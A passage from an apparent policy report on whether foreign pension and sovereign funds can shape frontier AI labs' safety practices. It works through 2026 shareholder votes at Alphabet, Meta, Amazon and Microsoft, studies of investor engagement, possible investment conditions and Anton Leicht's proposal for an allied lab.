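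Japan's government seems to understand how little SoftBank's stake guarantees. It has committed up to ¥1 trillion ($6.2 billion) over five years to a domestic AI model, partly to rely less on American and Chinese technology (Chen, 2026, *Japan launches US$6.2 billion AI initiative*). A programme of that size must have been in preparation well before June, although the news appeared on the day Anthropic's models returned. SoftBank, Japan's largest investor in OpenAI, leads the consortium that will build the model. It is thus also helping Japan manage without OpenAI, which might in time make any threat by SoftBank to take its business elsewhere slightly more believable.

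### The search for an effect on safety policy

There is no documented case of an outside investor making a frontier lab's safety policy stricter or looser. The court exhibits, company announcements and press reports on these episodes record many investor requests about share structures, revenue, directors, data centres and sales, but none from an outside investor about which tests a model should pass or when a lab should hold one back.

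There is also no documented case of a lab refusing such a request. If Ontario Teachers' had asked Anthropic for an independent safety audit and Anthropic had said no, that would be evidence that small shareholders lack power. Without such a case, it is unclear whether the investors have no influence over safety or have never tried to use it.

Microsoft came closest of any investor to a formal role in safety, through a joint board set up with OpenAI to review the safety of new models before release. The New York Times reported in 2024 that Microsoft had tested an early version of GPT-4 on users in India without the board's approval. Microsoft first denied this, then confirmed it. Microsoft had far more access to OpenAI than any foreign investor has had to either lab, including a right to place 20 of its own employees there, but in this case it bypassed the safety process to test a product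 sooner.

### Why so few cases are visible

Most of what is known about Microsoft's influence in 2023 is public only because Musk sued. As GeekWire points out, his lawyers chose the exhibits to support his claims, so the exhibits overrepresent moments when Microsoft looked powerful. The names of the possible directors still stayed hidden for two and a half years. Nobody has forced SoftBank to publish Son's 2025 messages to Altman. Morrison Foerster's *Advising Visionaries on the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, a promotional account by SoftBank's lawyers, mentions each side's rights and restrictions under that year's investment contract but doesn't list them.

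Lawsuits and leaks are also more likely to reveal conflict than agreement. If an investor asked for a change and the lab quietly agreed, neither would have a reason to sue, and staff would have little to leak. A lab may also avoid a decision because it expects investors to object, and then there would be no request to find.

Investors also choose what to publicise. SoftBank announces joint ventures because they make its investment look productive, but it would gain nothing from disclosing that it had asked OpenAI to release a model sooner. A pension fund that had persuaded a lab to adopt stricter testing, by contrast, would probably want its members to know, and Canadian funds regularly publish reports on how they engage with companies. The Canadian funds' silence about the frontier labs is therefore somewhat more informative than SoftBank's.

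## Voting records and statistical studies of pension and sovereign funds

Investors' private talks with OpenAI and Anthropic leave few traces, but listed companies must publish shareholder vote results, and some funds publish their own votes. The four most relevant companies are Alphabet (Google's owner) and Meta, which train their own frontier models, and Amazon and Microsoft, which are among the largest backers of Anthropic and OpenAI. Pension and sovereign funds own shares in all four, so their votes show what such funds want from AI companies when they can make formal requests.

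### What the funds publish about AI

Norway's sovereign fund, the largest in the world, has published the most. Its manager, Norges Bank Investment Management, set out its view in *Responsible artificial intelligence* (Tangen and Smith Ihenacho, 2023). It holds boards accountable for how companies develop and use AI. It wants companies to explain how they designed, trained and tested their systems, to put extra controls on any that could do particularly severe harm, and to have independent verification and regular audits. That would be a demanding standard for a frontier lab, and no outside investor is known to have asked OpenAI or Anthropic for as much.

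Norges Bank Investment Management's *Responsible investment 2025* lists 3,198 meetings with 1,341 companies in the year but has no separate category for AI. Of the meetings about governance and sustainability, 863 covered capital management, 422 climate change and 16 data privacy. Any talks about AI must have been recorded under headings such as human rights or "other". The fund describes itself as a minority shareholder that doesn't micromanage boards, and it voted with them on 94% of resolutions.

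Norway's sovereign wealth fund now owns a small stake in the frontier lab xAI through SpaceX, which took over xAI and then listed in June 2026. At the end of that month, the fund held 0.05% of SpaceX's shares but only 0.01% of the votes, according to Universal Asset Owners (2026). Universal Asset Owners also calculated that 11.3% of the fund's share portfolio is in companies where its share of the votes is smaller than its share of the ownership.

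In its 2026 survey *AI Stewardship in Motion*, the American group Majority Action ranks European and British investors ahead of American ones on AI. It attributes their lead to broader ideas of fiduciary duty and stricter AI laws, and names the British pension fund Railpen and the asset manager L&G alongside Norway's fund.

In Canada, the smaller investors have been the most visible. In 2026 the non-profit SHARE, which represents investors in talks with companies, filed a shareholder proposal at Alphabet for the United Church of Canada's pension plan, and Vancity Investment Management filed another. Neither CPP Investments nor Ontario Teachers', the two Canadian funds with stakes in Anthropic, was the lead filer of any proposal at Alphabet that year. SHARE's *Investor Advocacy on Responsible Artificial Intelligence* (2026) argues that responsible AI is financially material. CPP Investments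 worked with the World Economic Forum on the *Responsible AI Playbook for Investors* (2024), which encourages investors to raise the subject with companies they own.

GIC and Temasek don't publish their votes company by company, so outsiders can't tell what either has supported. Japanese law stops the Government Pension Investment Fund, one of the world's largest pension funds, from picking shares itself. The outside managers that hold its shares also vote them, so the fund would have to go through those managers to raise any view about Google's models with Alphabet.

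### The 2026 votes

The table covers ten AI-related requests from the annual meetings that Alphabet, Amazon and Meta held in May and June 2026. Alphabet's figures come from *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* (2026), an analysis of the company's filings. The figures for Amazon and Meta come from *A Look at 2026 Big Tech Shareholder Proposals* (2026) by Glass Lewis, which advises large investors on how to vote. The fund's votes come from the records that Norges Bank Investment Management publishes.

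| Company | Request | Support | Estimated support without founders' extra votes | Norway's fund | Company's response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet | Report on meeting climate goals despite AI's energy use | 7.3% | 23% | Against | Said its environmental reports were enough |
| Alphabet | Report on water use in AI development | 1.5% | 5% | Against | Said its sustainability reports were enough |
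| Alphabet | Report on risks to users' and cloud customers' data | 6.0% | 19% | For | Cited its privacy framework |
| Alphabet | Write AI oversight into the audit committee's charter | 3.7% | 11% | Against | Cited a risk committee created in October 2025 |
| Alphabet | Outside assessment of AI-generated misinformation | 9.3% | 29% | For | Cited its AI Principles |
| Alphabet | Report on oversight of AI training data | 12.2% | 38% | Against | Cited its data governance |
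| Amazon | Report on data centres and climate goals | 18.4% | Not applicable | Against | Said its climate reports were enough |
| Meta | Report on improper use of data to train AI | 10.2% | About 30% | Against | Opposed it |
| Meta | Report on data centres and climate goals | 6.9% | About 20% | Against | Said its climate reports were enough |
| Meta | Report on chatbots and data protection | Under 10.2% | Under 30% | For | Opposed it |

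No request in the table concerns tests for dangerous abilities or the conditions for delaying a model. SHARE's proposal about the audit committee comes closest, asking for formal oversight of responsible AI development and of risks to human rights. Its text appears in *Formal Oversight of AI Development and Deployment*, from the database of PRI, a UN-backed investor network. Even if the proposal had passed, Google could have released the same models on the same dates.

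Norway's fund backed three of the ten requests. It supported requests for reports when it thought a company disclosed too little, and opposed them when it saw no significant gap in disclosure. This explains why it could say in 2023 that boards were accountable for AI and then vote against changing a board committee's charter. The fund's critics say it often votes for less than it asks for. A Norwegian environmental group studied 23 of its climate votes and concluded that they fell short of its stated ambitions, according to a Reuters story on KFGO.

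Among other European funds, the Italian manager Anima declared a vote for Alphabet's data privacy proposal and Spain's Kutxabank Gestión declared a vote against it, according to the PRI.

### How much founders' votes matter

Alphabet's founders and other insiders hold nearly all of its Class B shares, which have ten votes each. There are 835.8 million of these shares, so they carry 8.358 billion votes. On the misinformation proposal, shareholders cast 12.370 billion votes, counting abstentions, and 1.146 billion were in favour:

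1.146 ÷ 12.370 = 9.3% of all votes

1.146 ÷ (12.370 − 8.358) = 28.6% of votes from other shares

The second line assumes that every Class B share voted against. If some voted in favour or didn't vote, support among the other shareholders was lower, so 28.6% is an upper limit.

The same method gives a rougher estimate for Meta, where Glass Lewis puts the founder's share of the voting power at 60.8%. Barchart's *Meta Platforms investors reject proposals as Zuckerberg bets big on AI* reports that holders of just over 92% of the votes took part, so the other shareholders cast about 31.2 of every 100 available votes. The training-data proposal got 10.2% of the votes cast, or about 9.4 of every 100 available, which is equal to about 30% of the other shareholders' votes.

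The AI requests at Alphabet and Meta would have failed even without the founders' votes, because most other shareholders didn't want them. By contrast, a proposal to give every Alphabet share one vote won 31% of the vote, and an estimated 96% when Class B shares are excluded. At Palantir, a software company that its founders also control, 56% of investors outside the company backed a human rights assessment, according to Investor Advocates for Social Justice's *Ineffective, Inadequate, and Improper* (2026). ThePrint's *$2.3 trillion Norway fund backs human rights review* reports that Norway's fund supported every shareholder proposal there. Founder control can defeat a request that most other shareholders want, and it could do so at Anthropic.

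Glass Lewis found that average support for AI proposals at Alphabet, Amazon and Meta fell from 21.4% in 2024 to 9.8% in 2025 and 7.6% in 2026. Much of the latest fall came from a change in which proposals were voted on, since support for repeated ones hardly changed. Support for the training-data proposal went from 12.3% to 12.2% at Alphabet and rose slightly at Meta, while support for the climate proposal at Amazon fell by less than two percentage points. Funds have also become more reluctant to back sustainability proposals of any kind. Norway's fund supported 160 in 2024 and 73 in 2025, according to IPE (2026).

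### The 2025 votes and Microsoft

Microsoft has no founder with extra votes. Its 2026 annual meeting is on 8 December, so its latest voting results are from 2025. The table's Microsoft results come from Microsoft (2025), and its Alphabet results come from TechGraph's *Alphabet shareholders reject all 13 proposals, re-elect entire board*.

| Company | Request in 2025 | Support |
|---|---|---|
| Alphabet | Human rights assessment of AI-driven advertising | 14.3% |
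| Alphabet | Report on oversight of AI training data | 12.3% |
| Alphabet | Action on discrimination in generative AI | 0.5% |
| Amazon | Report on data centres and climate goals | 20.1% |
| Meta | Report on improper use of data to train AI | 9.9% |
| Microsoft | Report on data centres in countries with human rights problems | 27.5% |
| Microsoft | Report on checks against customers' human rights abuses | 26.3% |
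| Microsoft | Report on oversight of AI training data | 13.4% |
| Microsoft | Report on AI tools for oil and gas | 8.8% |
| Microsoft | Report on censorship in generative AI | 0.7% |

Support for the advertising proposal at Alphabet would have been roughly 43% without the Class B votes, assuming the number of Class B shares was about the same as in 2026. Amazon's shareholders also rejected proposals on training data and on the board's oversight of AI and human rights. Norway's fund opposed both, as well as the climate proposal, according to Norges Bank Investment Management's voting record.

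Sources disagree on how the Norwegian fund voted on a proposal about Microsoft's human rights checks. In *Norway*, Skjeseth (2025) summarises a Bloomberg report and says the fund voted against it. ADL, an American group that campaigns against antisemitism, published a statement saying the fund voted in favour. That statement may mistakenly describe the vote on another proposal, about data centres, which Reuters reported the fund would support. The fund's 1.35% stake in Microsoft was then worth about $50 billion, several times the value of GIC's stake in Anthropic. Each Microsoft share carries one vote, but the fund's support couldn't bring either proposal close to a majority.

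### When a company acts on a vote that failed

Shareholder campaigners object that these totals understate their influence, because a board may act on a proposal that loses. There is good evidence for this in general. Grewal, Serafeim and Yoon (2016), in *Shareholder Activism on Sustainability Issues*, studied 2,665 proposals at American companies. Hardly any won a majority, yet companies that received a proposal tended to improve afterwards on the issue it raised. The study measured improvement using ratings of environmental and social performance, which rely heavily on company disclosures, so some of it may have been better reporting. Companies facing a proposal may also have been under pressure from customers or regulators.

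A shareholder proposal that fails can also gain enough support to pass later. At ExxonMobil, a proposal for a report on climate policy won 38% of the vote in 2016 and 62% a year later, and the company then published a report. Outside investors cannot reach a majority on their own at companies where founders hold most of the votes.

The AI cases are weaker. Alphabet created its Risk and Compliance Committee in October 2025, months before shareholders voted on SHARE's proposal, and then cited the committee as a reason to oppose the proposal. *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* treats this as the only proposal that changed what the company did. SHARE (2026) disagrees, saying in its press release that Alphabet's board had eliminated clear accountability for AI risks. The committee met once in 2025, which doesn't show which account is right.

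Microsoft's case shows how hard it is to attribute a company's actions to a shareholder vote. In 2025 the company found that an Israeli military unit had stored mass surveillance data in its cloud. It cut off some of the unit's services that September, after press reports but before the December vote. In June 2026 it published a summary of its review, which the proposal's supporters call inadequate. The 26% vote may have encouraged Microsoft to publish, but the company had already withdrawn the services. Fifty-six shareholders have filed the proposal again. They hold more than $300 million in Microsoft shares, nearly four times as much as the first filers held.

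Shareholders may soon lose the federal right to put such questions on the ballot. *Rescission of Rule 14a-8's Federal Regulation of Shareholder Proposals* (SEC, 2026) proposes leaving the matter to state law and companies' own rules. Campaigners were still lobbying Congress against the plan on 1 December (McRitchie, *Lobby Day*, 2026). Microsoft has agreed to preserve the right through 2027 whatever happens, according to Holloway's *Microsoft to preserve shareholder proposal rights through 2027* (2026). Amazon's record suggests why the rule matters. In 2025, SEC staff allowed it to exclude five of the twelve proposals it objected to. In 2026, the staff stopped reviewing such requests, and none of the seven proposals Amazon objected to reached a vote. If the rule is rescinded, GIC or a Canadian fund might never get to vote on an AI question at newly listed Anthropic.

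### Investor coalitions

The World Benchmarking Alliance, a non-profit that ranks companies on social goals, convenes the largest coalition on AI, the Collective Impact Coalition for Ethical AI. By November 2025 the coalition had 64 investors managing $11.3 trillion, according to the Alliance's *Plugging the AI Transparency Gap* (2025). PRI (2025) names Candriam, Fidelity International, Boston Common and the French asset manager Amundi among the supporting investors. The investors ask technology companies for policies, governance structures and disclosures that protect human rights.

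The coalition mainly measures how companies respond to its letters and meetings, and its progress report tracks these responses company by company. The responses are useful for deciding which companies to press next, but they can't show that the coalition caused a new policy, because companies faced similar demands from the EU's AI Act and corporate customers over the same years.

The assets that coalitions announce can also overstate their voting power. More than 40 investors with $1.15 trillion in assets backed the 2026 proposal on Alphabet's handling of customer data, according to Fortune's *World's largest sovereign wealth fund backs push for Google oversight* (2026). But they owned only $2.2 billion of Alphabet's shares, or 0.05% of a company worth $4.4 trillion. Most of the 744 million votes for the proposal must have come from investors outside the group, including Norway's fund.

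### Does private engagement work?

*Active Ownership* (2015), by Dimson, Karakaş and Li, is the best-known study of private pressure. It uses the records of one large institutional investor, which made 2,152 requests to 613 American companies about environmental, social and governance matters between 1999 and 2009. About 18% of the requests succeeded, typically after two or three rounds over a year and a half. In the year after the investor first made a request that eventually succeeded, the company's shares rose about 7% more than comparable shares. There was no unusual price movement after failed requests.

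The records are detailed, but they come from one investor, which chose its targets and judged its own success. It may have picked companies that were about to change anyway. Returns may also have been higher because well-run companies find it easier to agree.

In a later paper, *Coordinated Engagements*, the same three economists studied nearly 1,000 companies that groups of investors had approached through PRI between 2007 and 2017. Groups did better when one investor led and others supported it, and when the leader came from the company's own country. These findings are discouraging for a Singaporean or Canadian fund acting alone, although it could recruit an American partner. SHARE's proposal at Alphabet got 3.7% of the vote even with an American partner, the fund manager Parnassus.

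Norway's fund tested its own record on climate by comparing 59 companies it had pressed to set science-based net-zero targets with similar companies it hadn't pressed. About ten of the 59 (17%) had set such targets, a higher rate than among the similar companies. The comparison is better evidence than a simple count of successes, but ten companies is a small number, and the matching may not account for the fund's reasons for choosing those 59.

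*Does Socially Responsible Investing Change Firm Behavior?* (Heath, Macciocchi, Michaely and Ringgenberg, 2023) reached a more sceptical result. It found that socially responsible funds choose companies that already pollute less and treat workers better, and that these companies don't noticeably change after the funds buy in. The funds also made little use of shareholder proposals. The two sets of findings are compatible because owning shares in a company is different from asking it for something. On this evidence, Ontario Teachers' decision to buy into a lab that it considered safety-minded is no reason to expect the lab to become safer.

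The 18% success rate in *Active Ownership* probably overstates how often an investor could get a frontier lab to change its model testing. The companies in the study mostly had dispersed shareholders, who could embarrass or replace directors. An investor asking for an emissions target can also point to a common standard and to rivals that have adopted it. An investor asking a lab to run a harder test for biological risks needs specialist knowledge, may never see the full results and may be asking for a delay that costs billions. Requests to publish a policy or hire an outside auditor look more like the requests that succeeded in the study.

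### What sovereign ownership does to a company

Bortolotti, Fotak and Megginson (2015), in *The Sovereign Wealth Fund Discount*, compared 1,018 purchases of listed companies' shares by sovereign funds with 5,975 by private financial institutions, all between 1980 and 2012. Share prices rose when a sovereign fund invested, but by less than when a private investor did. Over the next three years, the sovereign funds' companies also had falling returns on assets and slower sales growth. The gap was wider when a fund took a board seat, or when a tightly government-controlled fund bought a larger stake. Bortolotti, Fotak and Megginson attribute these results to political interference.

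*The Impact of Sovereign Wealth Funds on Corporate Value and Performance* (Fernandes, 2014) found instead that companies with sovereign owners had higher valuations. Fernandes compared companies by who owned them, so his result may partly reflect funds choosing good companies. Bortolotti and colleagues measured the market's reaction to a purchase and tried to correct for that choice, so their study is better evidence of what a fund does after it buys.

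GIC, the Qatar Investment Authority and MGX have no known board seats at OpenAI or Anthropic, so the mechanism the study found most harmful is largely missing. The result also doesn't distinguish good influence from bad. If a government used its fund to make a lab test a model for another three months, sales would grow more slowly, and the study's method would count the delay as a loss of value.

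### Whether selling shares hurts a company

In *The Impact of Impact Investing*, Berk and van Binsbergen ask how much it costs a company when ethical investors refuse to own it. The investors who remain have to hold more of its shares than they otherwise would, and they want a higher return for the extra risk. In a simple model of this kind, the required return rises by

*A* × *x* × *q*/(1 − *q*) × *σ*² × (1 − *ρ*²),

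where *A* measures investors' dislike of risk, *x* is the company's share of all investable wealth and *q* is the share of wealth whose owners refuse to hold it. The volatility of its returns is *σ*, and *ρ* is their correlation with the rest of the market.

Suppose a lab made up 1% of investable wealth and owners of 10% of all wealth boycotted it. With *A* at 3, volatility of 60% and a correlation of 0.5, the increase in the required return is 3 × 0.01 × 0.111 × 0.36 × 0.75, or 0.09 percentage points. A lab whose investors otherwise wanted 15% a year would have to offer 15.09%. If owners of half of all wealth boycotted it instead, it would have to offer about 15.8%.

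Berk and van Binsbergen calibrated their model to real ethical investing and estimated an effect too small to change companies' decisions. They also found no detectable change in share prices when companies joined or left an index of socially responsible firms. They conclude that ethical investors should buy shares and use their votes, but this advice is less helpful where those investors can't win a vote.

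*Climate Capitalists* (Gormsen, Huber and Oh, 2023) challenges the small estimate, using what companies told investors about their cost of capital. Since 2016, green companies have reported a cost of capital about one percentage point lower than polluting companies, after years with no difference. Managers act on the figure they believe, so ethical investing could affect their decisions even if market prices barely move.

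A higher cost of capital may also make a company behave worse. *Counterproductive Sustainable Investing* (Hartzmark and Shue, 2023) found that polluting companies pollute more when financing becomes expensive, because short-term savings then matter more to them. An AI lab short of money might cut safety testing for the same reason, though nobody has measured this.

A boycott could hurt a lab more than these studies suggest, because labs keep selling new shares to pay for computing power. But Anthropic's IPO drew so much money that the price would have changed little if a few pension funds had refused to buy.

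## Proposals for using capital as leverage and the arguments against them

Refusing to buy a lab's shares has little effect on the lab, so an investor that wants safer models would probably achieve more by offering money with conditions. Few people have published plans for doing this. Most of the relevant writing is about "middle powers" (advanced economies other than the United States and China), and one of the best-known writers on them thinks they should stop trying to influence how American labs develop AI.

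### Leicht's case against trying

In *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong*, Anton Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, argues that middle powers can no longer steer frontier development in the US or China. He says foreign rules work best when few politicians are paying attention, but AI is now a major political issue, and a developer that finds a foreign rule too burdensome can ask the US government for help. Open attempts to constrain American companies from abroad, he adds, also make AI safety look like a foreign cause to American voters. He would prefer that safety advocates instead help middle powers defend themselves against AI misuse and economic decline.

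His examples are the EU's AI Act, appeals at the United Nations and a plan by the campaign groups Conjecture and ControlAI that relies on threats to sabotage digital infrastructure. He doesn't discuss shareholders, but part of his argument applies to them. If a group of foreign funds made a demand that a lab disliked, the lab could complain to the US government, which can review foreign investors' stakes and has many other ways to pressure their governments.

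Leicht thinks outside influence works best when it attracts little attention, though, as a private request from a shareholder would. He also complains that safety advocates ask countries to sacrifice their own interests for the world's, but that complaint doesn't apply to a pension fund that asks about safety to protect its investment. His argument is therefore strong against a public campaign by state funds and weaker against a quiet request from a single investor, although a single investor also has the least bargaining power.

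Leicht accepts that middle powers might influence development if they first became stronger. In *A Roadmap For AI Middle Powers*, he suggests that they specialise in things AI companies will need, such as chip-making equipment, robotics and industrial data, and trade these for access to models. The blogger guywj, in *The Future's Not Set*, wants several countries to pool such assets and bargain together, but concedes that the best existing example, the Dutch company ASML, is discouraging. ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, yet this gave the Netherlands almost no leverage in export control talks, because the US could press it on security, finance and trade.

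Money provides less leverage than ASML's machines because a lab can get it from many other sources. Samsung and SK hynix probably have more leverage as sellers of scarce memory chips than as Anthropic shareholders.

### The published case for using capital

The most direct proposal to use investment as leverage is one bullet point in a plan by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI. Middle powers would invest "billions or trillions" in leading AI companies after they go public, in return for guaranteed access to their models. The guarantee would not cover safety. Buying existing shares on the stock market would also bring the companies no money, so the plan could only work if the middle powers bought new shares directly from them.

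*Lead, Own, Share*, an essay on sovereign funds and advanced AI, argues more broadly that public ownership can shape how the technology develops. It considers stakes in frontier labs ranging from a small minority to full control. But Anthropic's founders and the OpenAI Foundation have kept investors from gaining control, which leaves only minority stakes.

Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026) describes four strategies: specialising in part of the supply chain, aligning with a superpower, sharing resources with other countries, or hedging by using several suppliers. Sharing is the closest to pooled investment. Chatham House recommends joint funds for data centres and models, common purchasing standards and collective bargaining with AI companies, which would give countries more influence as customers. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* also proposes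 that governments use their purchasing to support suppliers outside the US and China. A large customer has an advantage over a shareholder, who pays once, because it can decide each year whether to keep paying.

The United Arab Emirates has gone furthest in using capital and energy to bargain with the US. In May 2025 the two countries announced a 5-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi, and the Emirates pledged to help fund data centres of equal power in the US. Chatham House says Abu Dhabi won substantial concessions, including access to advanced models. Leicht says on the 80,000 Hours podcast that the Emirates were in no position to ask for much, since persuading the US to export the chips was hard enough. In both accounts the Emirates were bargaining for chips, data centres and access to models, and neither account mentions any say over how American labs test their models.

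The published case for using capital to improve safety is weak. The best evidence for it is the deadline SoftBank set for OpenAI's recapitalisation in 2025, but that was a commercial demand.

### Five possible conditions

A side letter could entitle an investor to a summary of a lab's safety tests before each major release. The investor would have to ask for this before investing, and a lead investor in a private round would have the best chance of getting it. GIC was in that position in Anthropic's Series G, and a large buyer of new OpenAI shares might be now. If the lab refused, it would lose one investor, which would hardly matter in a popular round. A breach would also be hard to detect, because the investor could compare the summary with what the lab publishes and with the findings of government testers but might never learn of a bad result the lab withheld. The letter could therefore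 require a senior executive to certify that the list of tests was complete, which would give the investor grounds to sue if the certificate was false.

An investor that pays in instalments has a stronger remedy. It could agree to pay the second and third only after an outside evaluator had reported on the lab's latest model. SoftBank could have asked for this in February 2026, when it promised OpenAI three payments of $10 billion. If OpenAI had refused and SoftBank had withdrawn, OpenAI would have had to replace up to $30 billion. A breach is easy to detect because the investor owes nothing until the report arrives.

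If the investment depends on an evaluator's report, the two sides have to agree on what the report must contain. An evaluator could certify that it had access to the model for six weeks, ran an agreed set of tests and gave the results to the board, but no careful evaluator would certify that the model was "safe". The lab would want both sides to choose the evaluator in advance, so that the investor couldn't use the condition as an excuse to demand a lower price. The investor would also have to be willing to withhold the money, which SoftBank would have found very difficult.

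Several small investors could share one observer on a lab's board. GIC and Ontario Teachers' are not large enough investors to expect a seat each, but they could make a joint request in a private funding round if together they supplied a noticeable share of the money. The lab would lose little by refusing and might have good reasons to. An observer appointed by a Singaporean fund would bring the stake under US security review, so the best fund to appoint the observer would be a Canadian one that qualified for an exemption. The observer could also have a conflict of interest. MGX, for example, holds shares in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, according to the newsletter aroko, and none of the three would want an observer who reported to a shareholder in its rivals.

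A shared observer would notice if the company stopped sending board papers. But boards usually keep the right to exclude observers from sensitive discussions, which would probably include discussions of a serious safety incident. At a listed company such as Anthropic, funds that received the observer's confidential reports might also have to stop trading its shares.

A bank could lend to a lab on condition that it publishes a safety policy and follows it. The nine banks behind OpenAI's $4 billion credit line could ask for such a covenant when the line comes up for renewal. OpenAI could refuse and find other banks, or do without the credit. The banks would need an auditor with access to the lab to check whether staff follow the policy. OpenAI and Anthropic already publish safety policies, so the covenant would mainly discourage them from weakening or withdrawing them.

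The banks would be unlikely to demand their money back over a breach, but they could charge more interest. Loans that tie interest to a company's environmental targets already work this way, usually adjusting the rate by less than a tenth of a percentage point. Even if OpenAI had borrowed the full $4 billion, an increase of that size would cost it less than $4 million a year. The banks would also need an agreed standard, as with the Equator Principles.

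Governments could offer data centres to a lab in return for access to its models. Leicht prefers this to the other options for middle powers. He told 80,000 Hours that a country able to build a gigawatt of capacity within one to two years could ask for the same access to commercial models as American customers get. The government would have to ask before the lab committed to the site, and a lab that refused would miss out on computing power it could use soon. A breach would be obvious, because a model would go on sale in America and not in the host country.

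The lab might not be able to keep its promise if the US government objected. Leicht answers that the lab and Nvidia would lobby Washington for an exemption, since they would have money at stake in the host country. His interviewer, Tom Reed (2026), doubted that this would have much effect. Reed cited a Wired report that the US restricted Anthropic's models in June partly because Anthropic had given the South Korean company SK Telecom access to one of them. Leicht replied that the June order wasn't a fair test of whether such lobbying would work, since American customers lost access too. He thinks data centres would help a country get ordinary commercial access, while access to restricted models would depend mostly on whether Washington trusted the country's security. Neither kind of access would make the lab more careful.

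### A joint offer worked through

Suppose a private lab worth $900 billion wants to raise $60 billion. Five foreign funds offer $4 billion each, together a third of the round, if the lab agrees to publish a safety report every quarter. Each report would list the tests the lab had run, the results, any serious incidents and any changes to its safety policy, and an outside auditor would check it. The lab's owners expect this to cost them $1 billion, mostly because a bad result might delay a model.

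What the owners would lose by refusing depends on who else wants to invest.

| If the lab refuses the funds' offer | Cost to existing owners | Would they accept the condition? |
|---|---|---|
| Others buy the $20 billion of shares at full price | Nothing | No |
| Others buy them at a 3% discount | $0.6 billion | No |
| Others buy them at a 10% discount | $2.1 billion | Yes |
| The whole round sells at a 10% discount | $6.2 billion | Yes |

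The funds would succeed if replacing them required a discount of more than about 5%. The table assumes that the owners care only about money. A lab that already wanted to publish such reports might accept the condition without financial pressure, while one that feared embarrassment might refuse even if replacing the funds required a much larger discount.

Each fund has a reason to leave the group. If the other four got the lab to accept the condition, the fifth would benefit from the reports anyway, and it could ask the lab for a larger allocation in return for dropping its demand. If two funds left, the remaining three would be offering only $12 billion, and the discount needed to win the condition would rise to about 8%. If three left, it would rise to nearly 12%.

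The funds could reduce this risk by putting their $20 billion into a joint company that would invest all of it or none. But a pension fund's directors would have to explain why they had tied up $4 billion and might miss a profitable investment.

A stock market listing weakens the plan further because the lab can then sell shares to thousands of buyers and doesn't need any one of them. The funds would keep some leverage if the lab still sold large blocks privately, as Anthropic did alongside its IPO. A group of funds could in principle make reporting a condition of such a purchase. Making the reports public would avoid giving some shareholders private information.

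Anthropic has little need to accept conditions now. Its IPO and the private sale raised roughly $117 billion after costs, and the five funds' $20 billion would add only about a sixth to that. Its business has also begun to pay for some of its growth. Silicon Continent's *Three theses on AI value capture* reports that in May the company told investors to expect its first quarterly operating profit, of about $559 million, though it expected to return to losses later in the year.

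The fall in AI shares in the autumn, however, suggests that investors could have leverage, especially over OpenAI, which is still private and has been struggling to raise $20 billion even at a reduced valuation. If the five funds offered the whole amount, they would be the lead investors and could set terms. OpenAI could still refuse, because its cash should last almost three years at this year's rate of spending, and the $20 billion would add only about five months. Five more months of funding might justify accepting a reporting condition, but not a veto over releases.

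The funds' position would improve if share prices kept falling, lenders became more cautious and OpenAI's spending grew. But a lab short of money would also be the least able to withstand a delay, so the funds would do better to agree on a standard condition before the next difficult funding round.

### Building an allied lab instead

Middle powers could also spend the money on a frontier lab of their own. In *The Moonshot*, Leicht (2026) estimates that this would cost about $500 billion over four years. He wrote it in June, just after the US government had forced Anthropic to withdraw its best models.

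| Item | Estimated cost |
|---|---|
| About 3 million advanced chips, in data centres using 5–6 gigawatts | $275–300 billion |
| Subsidies and payments to keep public support | $80 billion |
| Staff, including compensation for shares they would give up | $65 billion |
| Buying parts of existing AI companies | $25 billion |
| Computing power before the new data centres open | $25 billion |
| Electricity and improvements to the grid | $13 billion |
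| American coding agents for the first 18 months | $3 billion |
| Total | $486–511 billion |

Leicht says he isn't an expert on chips and that his numbers could be far off, but the largest one is plausible. The Stargate sites announced in 2025 were to cost over $400 billion for nearly 7 gigawatts. At that price, 5–6 gigawatts would cost about $290–340 billion, slightly more than he budgets. Some smaller figures are less consistent. He budgets $10 billion for 150 senior researchers at $5–8 million a year each, but their pay over four years would total only $3–5 billion. His $3 billion for electricity would cover 5.5 gigawatts for about a year at $60 a megawatt-hour, but none of these discrepancies changes the total much.

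The total is also reasonable compared with what the American labs have spent. OpenAI and Anthropic have together raised about $440 billion from investors, and other companies have paid for many of their data centres. But Leicht expects the price to rise by at least $100 billion for every six months of delay. He gave that estimate nearly six months ago, so by his reckoning the project would now cost about $600 billion.

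Leicht's other assumptions are more doubtful than his arithmetic. The project would need American chips, and the US could refuse to sell them. Leicht thinks the coalition could threaten to cut off chip-making machines and materials in return, and that Nvidia would argue for the sale because it wants more customers. He also expects many Americans to dismiss the project as hopeless and not try to stop it. That might let the first chip orders through, but the US would have more reason to intervene once the project started to succeed.

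Money may not be enough either. Leicht notes that Meta and xAI have struggled despite their wealth, yet he thinks a new organisation could deploy a frontier model about two years after its launch. It would need to recruit researchers from the American labs before those labs became more secretive. It would also start far behind on computing power. *Blueprint for Multinational AI Development* (2025), which argues for a joint project of this kind, counts the equivalent of 79,000 Nvidia H100 chips in the G7 countries other than the US, against 1,079,000 in the US. The count probably misses many chips, but the gap is very large.

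The coalition would be hard to hold together. Leicht wants the EU, Canada and Australia to start it, and doubts that Japan, South Korea or Britain would reliably join while they have good relations with Washington. Without Japan and South Korea, the project would lose two of the largest sources of capital. The two have already promised the US a combined $900 billion under their trade deals, far more than Leicht's project would cost. These deals show that governments can promise sums on this scale, but also that the US can effectively use tariffs to direct the money to itself. guywj thinks countries should first try bargaining together, using their existing industries as leverage, since this costs much less and would show whether they can stay united.

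Leicht himself expects that the project won't happen. He also dismisses cheaper versions that would stay a few months behind the frontier, arguing that allies can simply buy the best US models if the US shares them, and that a weaker model won't protect them if it doesn't. Japan's $6.2 billion programme for a domestic model is one of these cheaper versions. Leicht accepts that such models can have other benefits, and Japan's could still be useful for government data or Japanese industrial work.

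The coalition would at least control its own lab, so it could choose the leaders and require whatever safety tests it wanted. The same $500 billion would buy about a third of Anthropic at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, but with at most about a quarter of the general vote, and the founders could still outvote it. At OpenAI's March valuation of $852 billion, it would buy about 37% of the company in new shares, but the coalition would get no vote on who sits on the board. With its own lab, however, the coalition would have no control over other labs, and the added competition might make OpenAI and Anthropic less willing to delay a model.

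### Whether foreign governments should have a say

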